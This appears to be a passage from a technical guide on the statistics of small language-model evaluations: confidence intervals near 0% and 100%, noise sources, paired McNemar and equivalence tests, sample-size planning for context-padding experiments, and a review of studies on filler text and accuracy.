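The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 23 tests, each p-value must fall below about 0.2%, and the number of items needed at each context length to detect a fall from 80% to 70% rises from 290 to about 565. The number of possible comparisons grows quickly as conditions are added. Arawjo gives the example of eight models crossed with five prompts, which makes 40 conditions and 780 possible pairs.

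Bonferroni is too strict when conditions share items, because their results tend to rise and fall together. Arawjo's simulations favoured methods that use this overlap, such as the Romano–Wolf procedure, but only with at least 30 items. No correction can account for curves that the experimenter looked at and left out. Naming the main comparison beforehand avoids most of this problem. Rerunning a striking curve with new items is often the most convincing check, since a chance result is unlikely to repeat.

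### Scores near 0% and 100%

The usual 95% interval is the measured score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error depends on the true p, which is unknown, so the experimenter uses the measured score in its place. This works tolerably well for 40 right answers out of 50. For 50 out of 50, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval has no width and implies that the model can never fail. For 49 out of 50, the interval extends to 102%.

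The Wilson interval avoids this. It asks which true accuracies would make the measured score unsurprising, and uses the standard error that belongs to each of those accuracies. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models reason in games, writes the formula out, with z = 1.96 and p for the measured score:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

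| Right answers out of 50 | Usual normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 68.9% to 91.1% | 67.0% to 88.8% |
| 49 | 94.1% to 101.9% | 89.5% to 99.6% |
| 50 | 100% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% |
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% |

The collapse can also occur in larger samples. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in model output, gives the example of 180 successes in 180 attempts. The normal interval is again a single point at 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 97.9% to 100%.

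Bowyer and colleagues measured how often each type of interval contains a model's true accuracy. They simulated 80,000 test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items, setting the true accuracy for each. At 100 items, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer items. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed data, were also too narrow. The Wilson interval performed well.

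A simple Bayesian interval did too. This method starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. For 50 right answers out of 50, the interval runs from 93.0% to 99.95%. The simulation favoured this method, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same even spread that the method assumes. When they tried other spreads, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the normal ones.

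The Bayesian method also works for a difference between two lengths. If a model gets 40 of 50 short prompts right and 35 of 50 long ones, the 95% interval for the fall in accuracy is about −7 to +26 points, and the probability that accuracy is really lower on the long prompts is about 87%. This is weak evidence of a real fall, because a fall of 10 points or more turned up by chance in 13% of the flat-curve experiments.

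Arawjo's later simulations support the Wilson interval for a single score, and Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. For paired data, however, Arawjo found a better alternative to the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend. Miller had recommended the normal interval for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works well with thousands. For a score near 80%, the choice between the Wilson and normal intervals hardly matters even at 50 items, because their limits differ by only about two points. With that few items, both intervals are about 22 points wide.

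### No failures in 50

The choice matters much more in safety tests, where failures are rare. Suppose a tester pads 50 harmful requests to 100,000 tokens and the model refuses every one. If its true failure rate is r, the chance of 50 refusals is (1 − r)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when r is 5.8%, so a true failure rate of nearly 6% is consistent with seeing no failures. For n requests with no failures, this upper limit is approximately 3/n. The Wilson limit of 7.1% is higher because it belongs to a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one.

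The tester needs about 300 requests without a failure to put the upper limit on the failure rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to put it below 0.1%. A model that fails on 2% of long harmful requests has a 36% chance of completing a 50-request test without a failure, yet it would give about 200 harmful responses to 10,000 such requests.

Comparing two lengths is harder still. If the model never fails on 50 short requests and fails on 5 of 50 long ones, the difference is not quite significant on Fisher's exact test (p = 0.056), a standard test for small counts. The long requests would need six failures, or 12%, to pass the usual threshold. Fisher's test is overly cautious in small samples, as Bowyer and colleagues note, but no method can extract much information from so few failures. To tell whether length raises a failure rate from 0.5% to 1%, a tester needs thousands of requests at each length,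 or harder requests that the model fails more often.

### Three sources of noise

A score can vary because the experimenter happened to draw easy or hard items, because the model gives different answers to the same item, or because the grader makes mistakes. The standard error formula covers the first two sources of variation but does not separate them.

Two models can both have 80% accuracy in different ways. One solves the same 80% of questions every time and never solves the rest. The other has an 80% chance of solving any question on each attempt. If each model answers 50 new questions once, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 5.7 points. Averaging ten answers per question leaves the first model's standard error at 5.7 points but reduces the second's to 1.8.

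Sampling several answers to each question makes a test score less noisy, but only up to a limit. Miller works out a case in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Two answers per question instead of one cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated the noise from sampling answers and the noise from drawing questions across many benchmarks and model pairs. When two models answered the same questions, the noise from sampling answers was usually larger, so repeated answers were worth collecting. They also helped somewhat without matched questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy had to differ by 11 points to be significantly different with single answers, and by 8 with averaged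 ones. All of Wang's data came from tests of correctness, so refusals may behave differently.

Lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are) is a poor way to reduce noise in test scores. On one coding benchmark, Wang found that it reduced the variation between repeated answers to the same question but increased the variation between questions, so the total noise stayed about the same. Miller advises against it, partly because it can also change the average score.

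How much each kind of noise matters depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The choice of questions is a source of error only when estimating generalized accuracy, so those estimates have wider intervals. The announcement accompanied a longer study by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which also shows how to separate the variance due to the choice of questions from the variance due to sampling answers. An experimenter who runs the same 50 questions five times and plots the spread of the scores has measured only the noise from sampling answers. That spread can be small even when conclusions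 about other questions are very uncertain.

Adding test items doesn't necessarily reduce the effect of grader errors. Errors unrelated to prompt length can make a real trend slightly harder to detect. For example, a grader that wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect ones turns a fall from 80% to 70% into a fall from 77% to 68%. Errors that vary with length are worse, because they can create a false trend. Suppose accuracy is really 80% at every length, but the model phrases its answers to the longest prompts more loosely, and the grader rejects one in eight of the correct ones. The measured score falls to 70% at that length, and with 1,000 items per length this false decline would be highly statistically significant.

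The risk is greatest when another language model does the grading, because these graders have known biases, such as favouring longer or more confident responses. Researchers often check a grader against a few human ratings and trust it if the agreement is high. Arawjo simulated this practice with various biased graders. For ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, false alarms were most common when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers describe as almost perfect. This is probably because a precise grader has little random noise to mask a small consistent bias. For right-or-wrong scores, higher agreement reduced false alarms but did not eliminate them.

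Arawjo recommends correcting for the grader's bias with prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of the items, and researchers estimate the bias from the differences between those labels and the grader's, then adjust all the scores for it. By Arawjo's rule, the method needs at least 15 human labels, and preferably many more. In a length experiment, the labelled sample should include items from every length, because the bias may differ between lengths.

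### Variants of one task are not separate items

The standard error formula assumes independent items. Experimenters often reach 50 items by writing five variants of each of ten problems, with different names or numbers in each variant. The model probably solves all five variants of a problem or none of them, depending on whether it can do that kind of problem.

The usual adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per problem and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two variants of the same problem. With five variants and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples. The 95% margin in the running example grows from ±11 points to ±19, and the 50 items give about as much precision as 17 independent ones. If the variants of each problem always succeed or fail together, the experiment effectively has ten items and a margin of ±25 points.

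Many established benchmarks have clusters like these. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for the shared passages using real model scores, the standard error was three times as large as the simple formula gave. For a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages, it was nearly twice as large. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms*, where repeated trials shared the same prompt and game, allowing for clustering widened the intervals by a median factor of 4.1.

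Miller's adjustment estimates the correlation from the data, which requires many clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its intervals were still too narrow in small samples, and only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the clusters had the right coverage. A simpler and safer approach is to average the variants of each problem and treat the averages as the data, so that ten problems give ten data points.

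Repeated answers to the same question also form a cluster. Collecting five answers to each of ten questions reduces sampling noise, but it does not produce 50 independent items. If every item uses the same filler text, all the items form a single cluster, and the standard error across questions leaves out the variation between filler texts.

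## How to test for a trend, and how to show there is none

The easiest way to get more information from a small test set is to run the same items at every length, which is called pairing. If each length gets different questions, part of any gap between two scores arises because one set happened to be easier, and pairing removes that part.

### The same items, short and padded

Suppose a model answers 200 questions as short prompts, then answers the same 200 with filler added.

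| | Right when padded | Wrong when padded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when short | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Wrong when short | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. Someone who knew only those two scores would have to treat them as independent samples. The difference would then have a standard error of 4.2 points and a p-value of about 0.15, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

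McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 28 flips. The other 172 items came out the same both times, so they don't favour either length. If padding has no effect on accuracy, a flip is equally likely to go either way, and the 28 flips behave like 28 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [C(28,0) + C(28,1) + … + C(28,8)] / 2²⁸ = 0.036

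where C(28,k) is the number of ways to get k heads. The same responses that gave 0.15 now give a statistically significant fall.

The reason lies in the variance. Score each item's change as −1 if it turned wrong, +1 if it turned right and 0 if it stayed the same. The average change is −12/200, or −6 points. The variance of the change is the flip rate minus the square of the average, which is 0.14 − 0.0036 = 0.136. For independent samples, the two variances simply add up: 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.352. The general rule is

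Var(long − short) = Var(long) + Var(short) − 2 Cov(long, short)

The last term is the covariance, which measures how much the two scores rise and fall together. If the outcomes were unrelated, the model would get 80% × 74%, or 59.2%, of the items right both times. It got 70% right both times, so the covariance is 0.108. Subtracting twice that from 0.352 leaves 0.136. The standard error drops to 2.6 points. An unpaired experiment would need about 520 items at each length to match that.

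Miller's 2024 framework explains when to expect this gain by separating variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. Pairing removes variation that the two conditions share, such as the difficulty of the questions, but not the variation between answers. In Wang's HumanEval example, pairing alone cut the gap needed for significance from 11 points to 8, and pairing combined with averaging the answers to each question cut it to between 2 and 4.

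For planning, the number of paired items needed to detect a fall of d with 80% power is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (f − d²) / d²

where f is the flip rate. A fall from 80% to 70% took 290 fresh items at each length. With pairing and a flip rate of 14%, it takes about 100. A fall to 75% takes about 430 instead of 1,090.

Pairing doesn't help much with rare failures. If a model refuses all 50 short harmful requests and complies with 5 of the padded ones, all five flips go the same way, and McNemar's test gives p = 0.063, compared with 0.056 for the unpaired test. The short prompts produced no failures, so they don't show which requests are risky. With fewer than six flips, the two-sided test can't reach the 5% level. A few more can be enough if nearly all go the same way. In a worked example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), one method fixes 8 of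 another's errors on 20 problems and breaks 1 correct answer, which gives p = 0.039.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used a one-sided version of the test to check whether cheaper ways of running a model had damaged it. On about 25,000 questions, the test detected a loss of only 0.79 points, with a p-value of 0.00002. In the padding example, the one-sided p-value is 0.018. A one-sided test is legitimate only if the experimenter decided beforehand to look for harm alone. Filler sometimes improves answers, so the two-sided test is usually the better choice.

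### Flips that padding did not cause

In the table, 20 answers went from right to wrong with padding, and 8 went from wrong to right. Some of these answers might also have changed if the experimenter had run the short prompts again, so we can't conclude that padding caused all 28 changes.

If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, two attempts at the same prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). For a question it solves half the time, half of such pairs disagree. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the disagreement but often doesn't eliminate it, because rounding in the model's calculations depends on the hardware, the software and the other prompts in the batch.

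Kübler and colleagues measured this on Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero. Running the same command again flipped 1.31% of the scores. Switching to different software, a different type of chip or a single chip flipped 2.4% to 2.8%, although in theory none of these changes should affect the answers. Average accuracy hardly changed. At a temperature of 0.3, random sampling flipped about 20% of the scores on one large benchmark in each run, more than the 14% in the padding example.

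To show that padding changes individual answers even when the average stays the same, an experimenter needs a rerun baseline, which is the flip rate between two runs of the same short prompts. If a rerun of the 200 short prompts flips 20 answers, 11 one way and 9 the other, then most of the 28 flips under padding could have happened without any padding. The net loss of 12 items is still evidence of harm, because random flips balance out on average and McNemar's test already allows for them.

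A flip count alone is little guide to accuracy. In the same experiments, two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B flipped nearly the same share of scores, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second lost accuracy. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) covers 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on the same items. The typical flip rate was about five times the typical change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

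### What 10,000 tokens of gibberish did to eight models

In a July 2026 study, researchers looked for the same pattern with irrelevant context by putting filler in front of questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). They used 190 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 500 from each of the others. The eight main models included GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3.

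The default filler was 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words made of random letters. Other conditions used random real tokens, web pages, or 20 earlier questions and answers from the same benchmark.

Average accuracy barely changed. GPT-4.1's score stayed the same on MMLU-Pro and fell by 0.2 to 0.9 points on the other three benchmarks. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b were tested at several levels of reasoning effort, and the largest change was a 2.1-point drop for GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off.

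Results on individual questions changed much more, in both directions. Asked to pick the vowel without a vertical axis of symmetry, GPT-5.4 chose Z, which isn't a vowel, on the plain prompt and correctly chose E after the gibberish. It also correctly named Liverpool as the runner-up in a 2018–19 Champions League group on the plain prompt, but named Napoli after the gibberish.

To separate the effect of context from chance, the researchers collected 20 answers to each question with the filler and 20 without. This let them measure the change in each question's success rate, which is more informative than counting single flips. Their instability score measures how far these rates moved in either direction. They then simulated 1,000 experiments in which the context had no effect and subtracted the instability that appeared anyway. A second score covers only the questions with the largest falls.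 The results for MMLU-Pro, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Model | Instability, measured | Instability expected from chance | Remainder | Fall on the worst-hit questions, after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 8.5 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
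| Mistral Large 3 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 8.4 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Without the correction, nearly half of GPT-5.5's apparent instability would have been noise. On GPQA-Diamond, chance accounted for 5.3 of gpt-oss-120b's 6.6 points.

The worst-hit questions need the correction even more. If an experimenter picks the questions with the largest measured falls and reports their average fall, many of those questions will have been merely unlucky. The researchers checked for this by using half of the answers to pick the worst-hit questions and the other half to measure the fall. On MMLU-Pro, the fall was 12 points for GPT-5.5 and 52 for Mistral Large 3, close to the corrected figures in the table. The changes also replicated within each model. Across the eight models, the correlation between the changes measured in two random halves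 of the answers averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. The correlation between different models was near zero, so when one model gets a question wrong after gibberish, another isn't especially likely to get it wrong too.

Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to cause some instability, which generally grew at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. The damage to GPT-5.4's worst-hit questions kept increasing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Longer filler also affected different questions. For GPT-5.4, the changes at 10 and 100 tokens correlated at 0.59, but those at 10 and 10,000 tokens correlated at only 0.08. Sampling noise lowers both correlations, but it would not easily explain such a large difference.

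Requiring GPT-4.1 to reason step by step before answering reduced its corrected instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the drop on its worst-hit questions from 19.7 to 6.4 points. A low level of reasoning greatly reduced both measures for GPT-5.4, but going from medium to high effort didn't reduce the drop on its worst-hit questions any further.

The researchers avoided sampling noise in tests of smaller open models by measuring the probability that each model gave to the correct option. Using 1,000 tokens of filler and a sample of MMLU questions, they found that the chat versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B were less stable than the base versions they were trained from. The chat version of Qwen also lost 4.5 points of average accuracy, so the stable averages seen in the larger models don't hold for every model.

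This is good evidence that irrelevant text, at least up to 10,000 tokens, changes some answers without lowering the average score much, but it isn't direct evidence about inputs of 100,000 tokens or more. It is also a problem for small studies that describe individual failures, because a model that starts failing some questions after padding may start solving about as many others.

### One slope for the whole curve

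McNemar's test compares accuracy at two lengths. Testing every pair of lengths on a curve ignores their order. If the experimenter expects accuracy to fall steadily with length, they can test that directly by fitting a single slope.

Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the usual method is logistic regression, which fits a line to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of a right answer. At 80% accuracy the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 4, or 1.39. A model for padded items is

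log-odds(item i is right at length L) = a + b × log₂(L / L₀) + uᵢ

Here L₀ is the shortest length, b is the change in log-odds each time the length doubles, and uᵢ is an adjustment for how easy item i is. Using the logarithm of length makes the step from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens count as much as the step from 16,000 to 32,000. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% over four doublings, the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.85, which is about 0.13 per doubling.

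The item adjustment serves the same purpose as pairing. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) used the same form of regression, with an adjustment for each question, to relate features of a language model's reasoning to whether its answer was right. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models giving way to pressure from users, reused each item in five conditions, much as a padding experiment reuses it at five lengths. Differences between items made up about 45% of the variance on the log-odds scale, all of which a regression without item adjustments would have treated as noise.

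With item adjustments, b describes how the odds of a correct answer change with length for a single item, and the curve of average accuracy is flatter than b suggests. If items vary as much as they did in that study, b is roughly 1.4 times the slope of the averaged curve. It is therefore better to report the fitted accuracy at each length, in percentage points, alongside b.

Suppose accuracy falls steadily from 80% to 70% over five lengths, with different items at each length. A test of the slope needs about 230 items per length for 80% power. If the experimenter tests all ten pairs with a Bonferroni correction, the comparison of the shortest and longest lengths needs about 490 items per length. A single planned comparison of those two lengths needs 290 items at each and none in between, so it uses fewer items overall. The middle lengths add little to the estimate of a steady decline, but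 they are needed to check that the decline is steady.

The relationship between context length and accuracy may not be a straight line. Suppose accuracy is 80% at the first four lengths and 60% at the fifth. A straight line fitted to those scores falls by four points per step and passes through 68% at the longest length. It shows a decline across the first four lengths, where accuracy was constant, and understates the drop at the fifth. A line fitted to a U-shaped curve, with 80% at both ends and 66% in the middle, can have a slope of exactly zero. To detect both patterns, the experimenter can fit a second model that gives each length its own level, and use a likelihood-ratio test to see whether it fits clearly better than the line. With few items this test will miss moderate departures from a line, so the results should also include the measured score at each length.

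A single slope can also average over conditions that behave differently. In a word-list task from *Instruction Capacity* (2026), doubling the list's length lowered the log-odds of success by 1.4 to 1.8 for words at the start of the answer and by almost nothing for words far into it. The study replaced its separate length and position effects with one value for each combination of length and position. Padding experiments that vary both the length and the position of the filler need at least a separate length slope for each position. Models may need their own slopes too. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) fitted a common slope for the logarithm of a problem's length, plus a deviation for each model. It used problems at their original lengths, and longer problems may be harder, so the common slope doesn't isolate the effect of length.

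### "Not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Suppose an experimenter pads 50 questions with filler, and 4 answers change from right to wrong while 3 change from wrong to right. McNemar's test gives p = 1, but 50 questions are too few to rule out a 10-point fall in accuracy.

To show that an effect is absent or negligible, the experimenter needs an equivalence test. The experimenter chooses an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest change to treat as negligible, and then tests whether the data reject the assumption that the true change is at least that large. In the standard procedure, TOST (two one-sided tests), one test has to reject a fall as large as the margin and the other a rise as large as the margin, each at the 5% level.

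In practice this means calculating a 90% confidence interval for the change and checking that it lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests leaves 5% at one end.

For paired items, the interval is the net change plus or minus 1.645 × √((f − d²)/n), where d is now the measured change. With a margin of 5 points either way, four experiments with a flip rate of about 14% could turn out like this:

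| Items | Turned wrong | Turned right | Net change | 90% interval | McNemar p | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 3 | −2.0 points | −10.7 to +6.7 | 1.0 | Undecided |
| 200 | 20 | 8 | −6.0 points | −10.3 to −1.7 | 0.036 | A fall, possibly larger than the margin |
| 480 | 36 | 31 | −1.0 point | −3.8 to +1.8 | 0.6 | Any change is within the margin |
| 2,000 | 160 | 120 | −2.0 points | −3.4 to −0.6 | 0.02 | A fall, but within the margin |

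A large study can detect a change and also show that it is small, as in the last row. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, is an example. McNemar's test detected differences of at most 4.8 points between the two languages for four of its 12 models, and all 12 passed a paired equivalence test with a 10-point margin on 900 items.

### Choosing the margin

The margin defines what counts as "no effect", so it needs a reason that doesn't come from the results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points because the differences of interest were 30 to 48 points, and also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that.

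A margin can also be too wide for the claim it supports. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested for equivalence within 5 points but also counted a 5-point effect as meaningful, and it acknowledged that passing the test did not rule out an effect of about that size. For harmful requests, a 5-point margin would treat a rise in failures from 1% to 6% as negligible. A safety test usually needs a margin of one point or less, which requires far more test items.

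Many claims of equivalence have no margin. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance.

### How many items it takes to show there is no trend

If the true change is zero, the number of paired items needed for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × f / m²

where f is the flip rate and m the margin. With a flip rate of 14% and a margin of 5 points, this is 8.56 × 0.14 / 0.0025, or about 480 items.

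| Flip rate | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 170 | 480 | 1,070 |
| 14% | 480 | 1,330 | 3,000 |
| 20% | 690 | 1,900 | 4,280 |

This formula uses 1.28 instead of the earlier 0.84 because an unlucky sample can push the interval over either limit, so the 20% chance of missing is split into 10% for each. Singh's planning tables use 0.84, which gives 347 items for the same case and a power of only about 60%. Multiplying the counts in those tables by about 1.4 corrects for this.

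A small true effect makes equivalence much harder to show. If accuracy really falls by 2 points, the effect is only 3 points from the 5-point margin, and 80% power requires about 960 items instead of the 480 needed when there is no true change. If accuracy really falls by 5 points, the test will wrongly declare equivalence no more than about 5% of the time, whatever the sample size.

To claim that accuracy holds at every length, the experimenter has to show equivalence at each one. This doesn't require a Bonferroni correction, because a false claim would be accepted only if it passed the test at a length where the true change is too large. Requiring every length to pass does lower the power.

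### A plan for a padding experiment

The following plan assumes a question such as whether 128,000 tokens of neutral filler lower accuracy. The numbers are examples.

1. **Write down the claim, the main comparison and the margin.** One comparison, such as 2,000 against 128,000 tokens with one kind of filler, should carry the conclusion. The experimenter should also settle how to score refusals and cut-off answers before seeing any results. Singh froze the rules for that audit and dated every later change, which would work equally well here.

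2. **Run a pilot for the flip rate.** A hundred items are enough for a rough figure: the short prompts twice and the longest prompts once. The two short runs give the rerun baseline. Fourteen flips in 100 items leave a 95% interval of about 8% to 22% for the flip rate, so it is safer to plan for the upper end, which would take about 750 items for a 5-point margin. If no pilot is possible, Wang's rule of thumb for comparing two models on the same questions is that the variance of the difference is about p(1 − p), or 0.16 at 80% accuracy.

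3. **Choose lengths by equal ratios.** Lengths of 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens are evenly spaced on the log scale. Four is about the minimum for telling a steady decline from a cliff.

4. **Calculate the number of items for both possible conclusions.** The detection formula and the equivalence formula give different counts, and the experiment needs the larger one. Items that the model always or never solves rarely flip, and Kübler and colleagues recommend removing them from tests for harm. On one benchmark they removed almost half of the items and kept more than 85% of the flips. The remaining items are no longer a fair sample, though, so a margin in points no longer refers to the original test. The runs that select the items also shouldn't serve as the baseline.

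5. **Decide how many answers to collect per item.** Repeats help most when good items are scarce. In an example of Miller's with 198 questions, ten answers per question instead of one reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Suppose the flip rate is 14% under padding and 10% between reruns. Random variation between answers then accounts for 0.10 of the 0.14 variance, and five answers per item at each length cut the total to 0.06. The equivalence test needs about 205 items instead of 480, but about 2,050 model responses instead of 960. If new items are easy to write, they are a better use of the budget. With repeats, the data are the differences between each item's average scores, and McNemar's test no longer applies directly.

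6. **Group the errors by task.** For clusters of variants or repeated answers, Miller gives a formula for the standard error of a paired difference. A bootstrap that resamples whole tasks does a similar job. The experimenter should also assign several filler texts at random.

7. **Save every response with its item number, length, filler text and run number.** *The Deterministic Horizon* kept 5,000 individual outcomes for each condition but didn't link them across conditions, so its comparison had to rely on the averages of three runs.

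8. **Run the planned analysis, then explore.** The main result is the net change between the two chosen lengths with its 90% and 95% intervals. The slope, the check for a cliff or a U shape, and the flips in each direction next to the rerun baseline come after it. Singh recommends that researchers also state the number of items their margin required and release the results for each item.

Free software can do most of these calculations. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that takes a table of scores by item and model, and runs McNemar's test, permutation tests, cluster bootstraps, corrections for multiple comparisons and power calculations. To use it for padding, an experimenter can enter each length as if it were a separate model. For 25 or more flips, the library approximates McNemar's test, which gives a p-value of 0.038 instead of the exact 0.036 for the 20-to-8 example.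 Its documented methods don't include an equivalence test, but the experimenter can carry one out using a 90% confidence interval for the paired difference.

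## Accuracy when the added text is masked, blank, neutral or competing

Du and colleagues made the strongest case that length alone lowers accuracy. They tried to rule out the other explanations one at a time: that the model can't find the evidence, that the filler distracts it, that the evidence is too far from the question, and finally that the model reads the filler at all. Accuracy fell in every version. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, repeated the last step and got a similar fall, but argued that it measures something other than length. (This is Yinuo Liu, who had no part in *Lost in the Middle*.)

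### Essays, blanks and hidden filler

Du and colleagues split short problems into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. There were four tasks:

- VarSum, in which the evidence lists the values of 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three of them;
- GSM8K, with the school mathematics problem and its worked steps before the filler and the question itself after it;
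- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with the question before the filler and the four options after it;
- HumanEval, with the description of a function before the filler and the instruction to write it after.

The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, which advertise windows of 128,000 and 32,000 tokens.

Du and colleagues ran each problem a second time to check whether the models could still find the evidence, asking for a word-for-word copy of the evidence and question. Any difference from the original counted as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, the same number as without filler, but its accuracy on those problems was 24 points lower.

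Copying got worse in some of the longest prompts. Mistral's copying rate on MMLU fell by 29 points at 30,000 tokens, which is close to the limit of its context window. Worse copying explains less of the accuracy loss at 15,000 tokens, where copying fell by at most 8.2 points on any task while accuracy fell by 9 to 60 points.

A model that can copy a passage on request doesn't necessarily use it correctly when solving a problem, and the runs that measured accuracy didn't ask for a copy. "Perfect retrieval" in the study's title therefore means that the model could retrieve the evidence when asked. It may still have used the wrong variable or overlooked a condition when it answered.

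Next, Du and colleagues replaced the essays with whitespace to remove nearly all the content. They then moved the whitespace in front of the evidence, so that the evidence and question were together at the end. Finally, they put the filler back in the middle but masked it so the model could not attend to it. The table shows the change in accuracy at 30,000 tokens, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Accuracy without filler | Essays in the middle | Whitespace in the middle | Whitespace in front | Masked filler in the middle |
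|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | 96–97% | −85 | −48 | −20 | −50 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 86–88% | −12 | −7 | −7 | −20 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63% | −24 | −20 | −19 | −21 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57% | −48 | −32 | −18 | −50 |
| Mistral, VarSum | 66–68% | −66 | −28 | −17 | −34 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 64–71% | −34 | −30 | −8 | −15 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54% | −20 | −14 | −10 | −12 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 35% | −35 | −11 | −10 | −8 |

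Essays lowered accuracy more than whitespace did in every row, so content matters. Distance also matters, at least for some tasks. On VarSum, Llama lost 48 points with whitespace in the middle but only 20 with the same whitespace in front. On MMLU, moving the whitespace made almost no difference, and Llama still lost 19 points.

That 19-point loss is the strongest single result in favour of an effect of length. The filler was blank, the evidence was next to the question, and the test had 1,000 questions, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points. The MMLU prompt also restricted the answer to the number of the correct option, so the model could not reason in writing. Models that reason first tend to have steadier accuracy when irrelevant context is added, as GPT-4.1 did when it had to work step by step after 10,000 tokens of gibberish.

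Llama was less accurate with the filler masked than with visible blanks on all four tasks, though only slightly on VarSum and MMLU. On GSM8K, it was less accurate even than with visible essays. This is odd, because masking should remove all distraction and so give accuracy at least as good as with visible blanks. Either blanks help Llama a little or masking itself does some harm.

### Small tests and mismatched numbers

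Du and colleagues ran every experiment once, and some of the test sets were small. HumanEval, for example, has 164 problems, so the difference between two scores near 57% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points if the scores are treated as independent samples. Llama's 50-point drop with masked filler, from 94 solved problems to 12, is far outside that margin.

Mistral's 7.9-point drop with masked filler amounts to 13 problems, which is within the noise for an unpaired comparison. The drop might still be significant in a paired test, but that test requires each problem's outcome under both conditions, and the study reports only totals. The drop matters because Du and colleagues cite it as the minimum loss from masking, and Liu repeats that claim.

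The scores suggest the size of two other tests. Every VarSum score for Llama and Mistral is a whole percentage, which fits a test of 100 problems. Mistral's GSM8K scores with whitespace in the middle are 70%, 50%, 58%, 46% and 40% as the filler grows. These are all even numbers, which fits a test of 50 problems. With 50 problems, the 30-point drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain by nearly 20 points either way.

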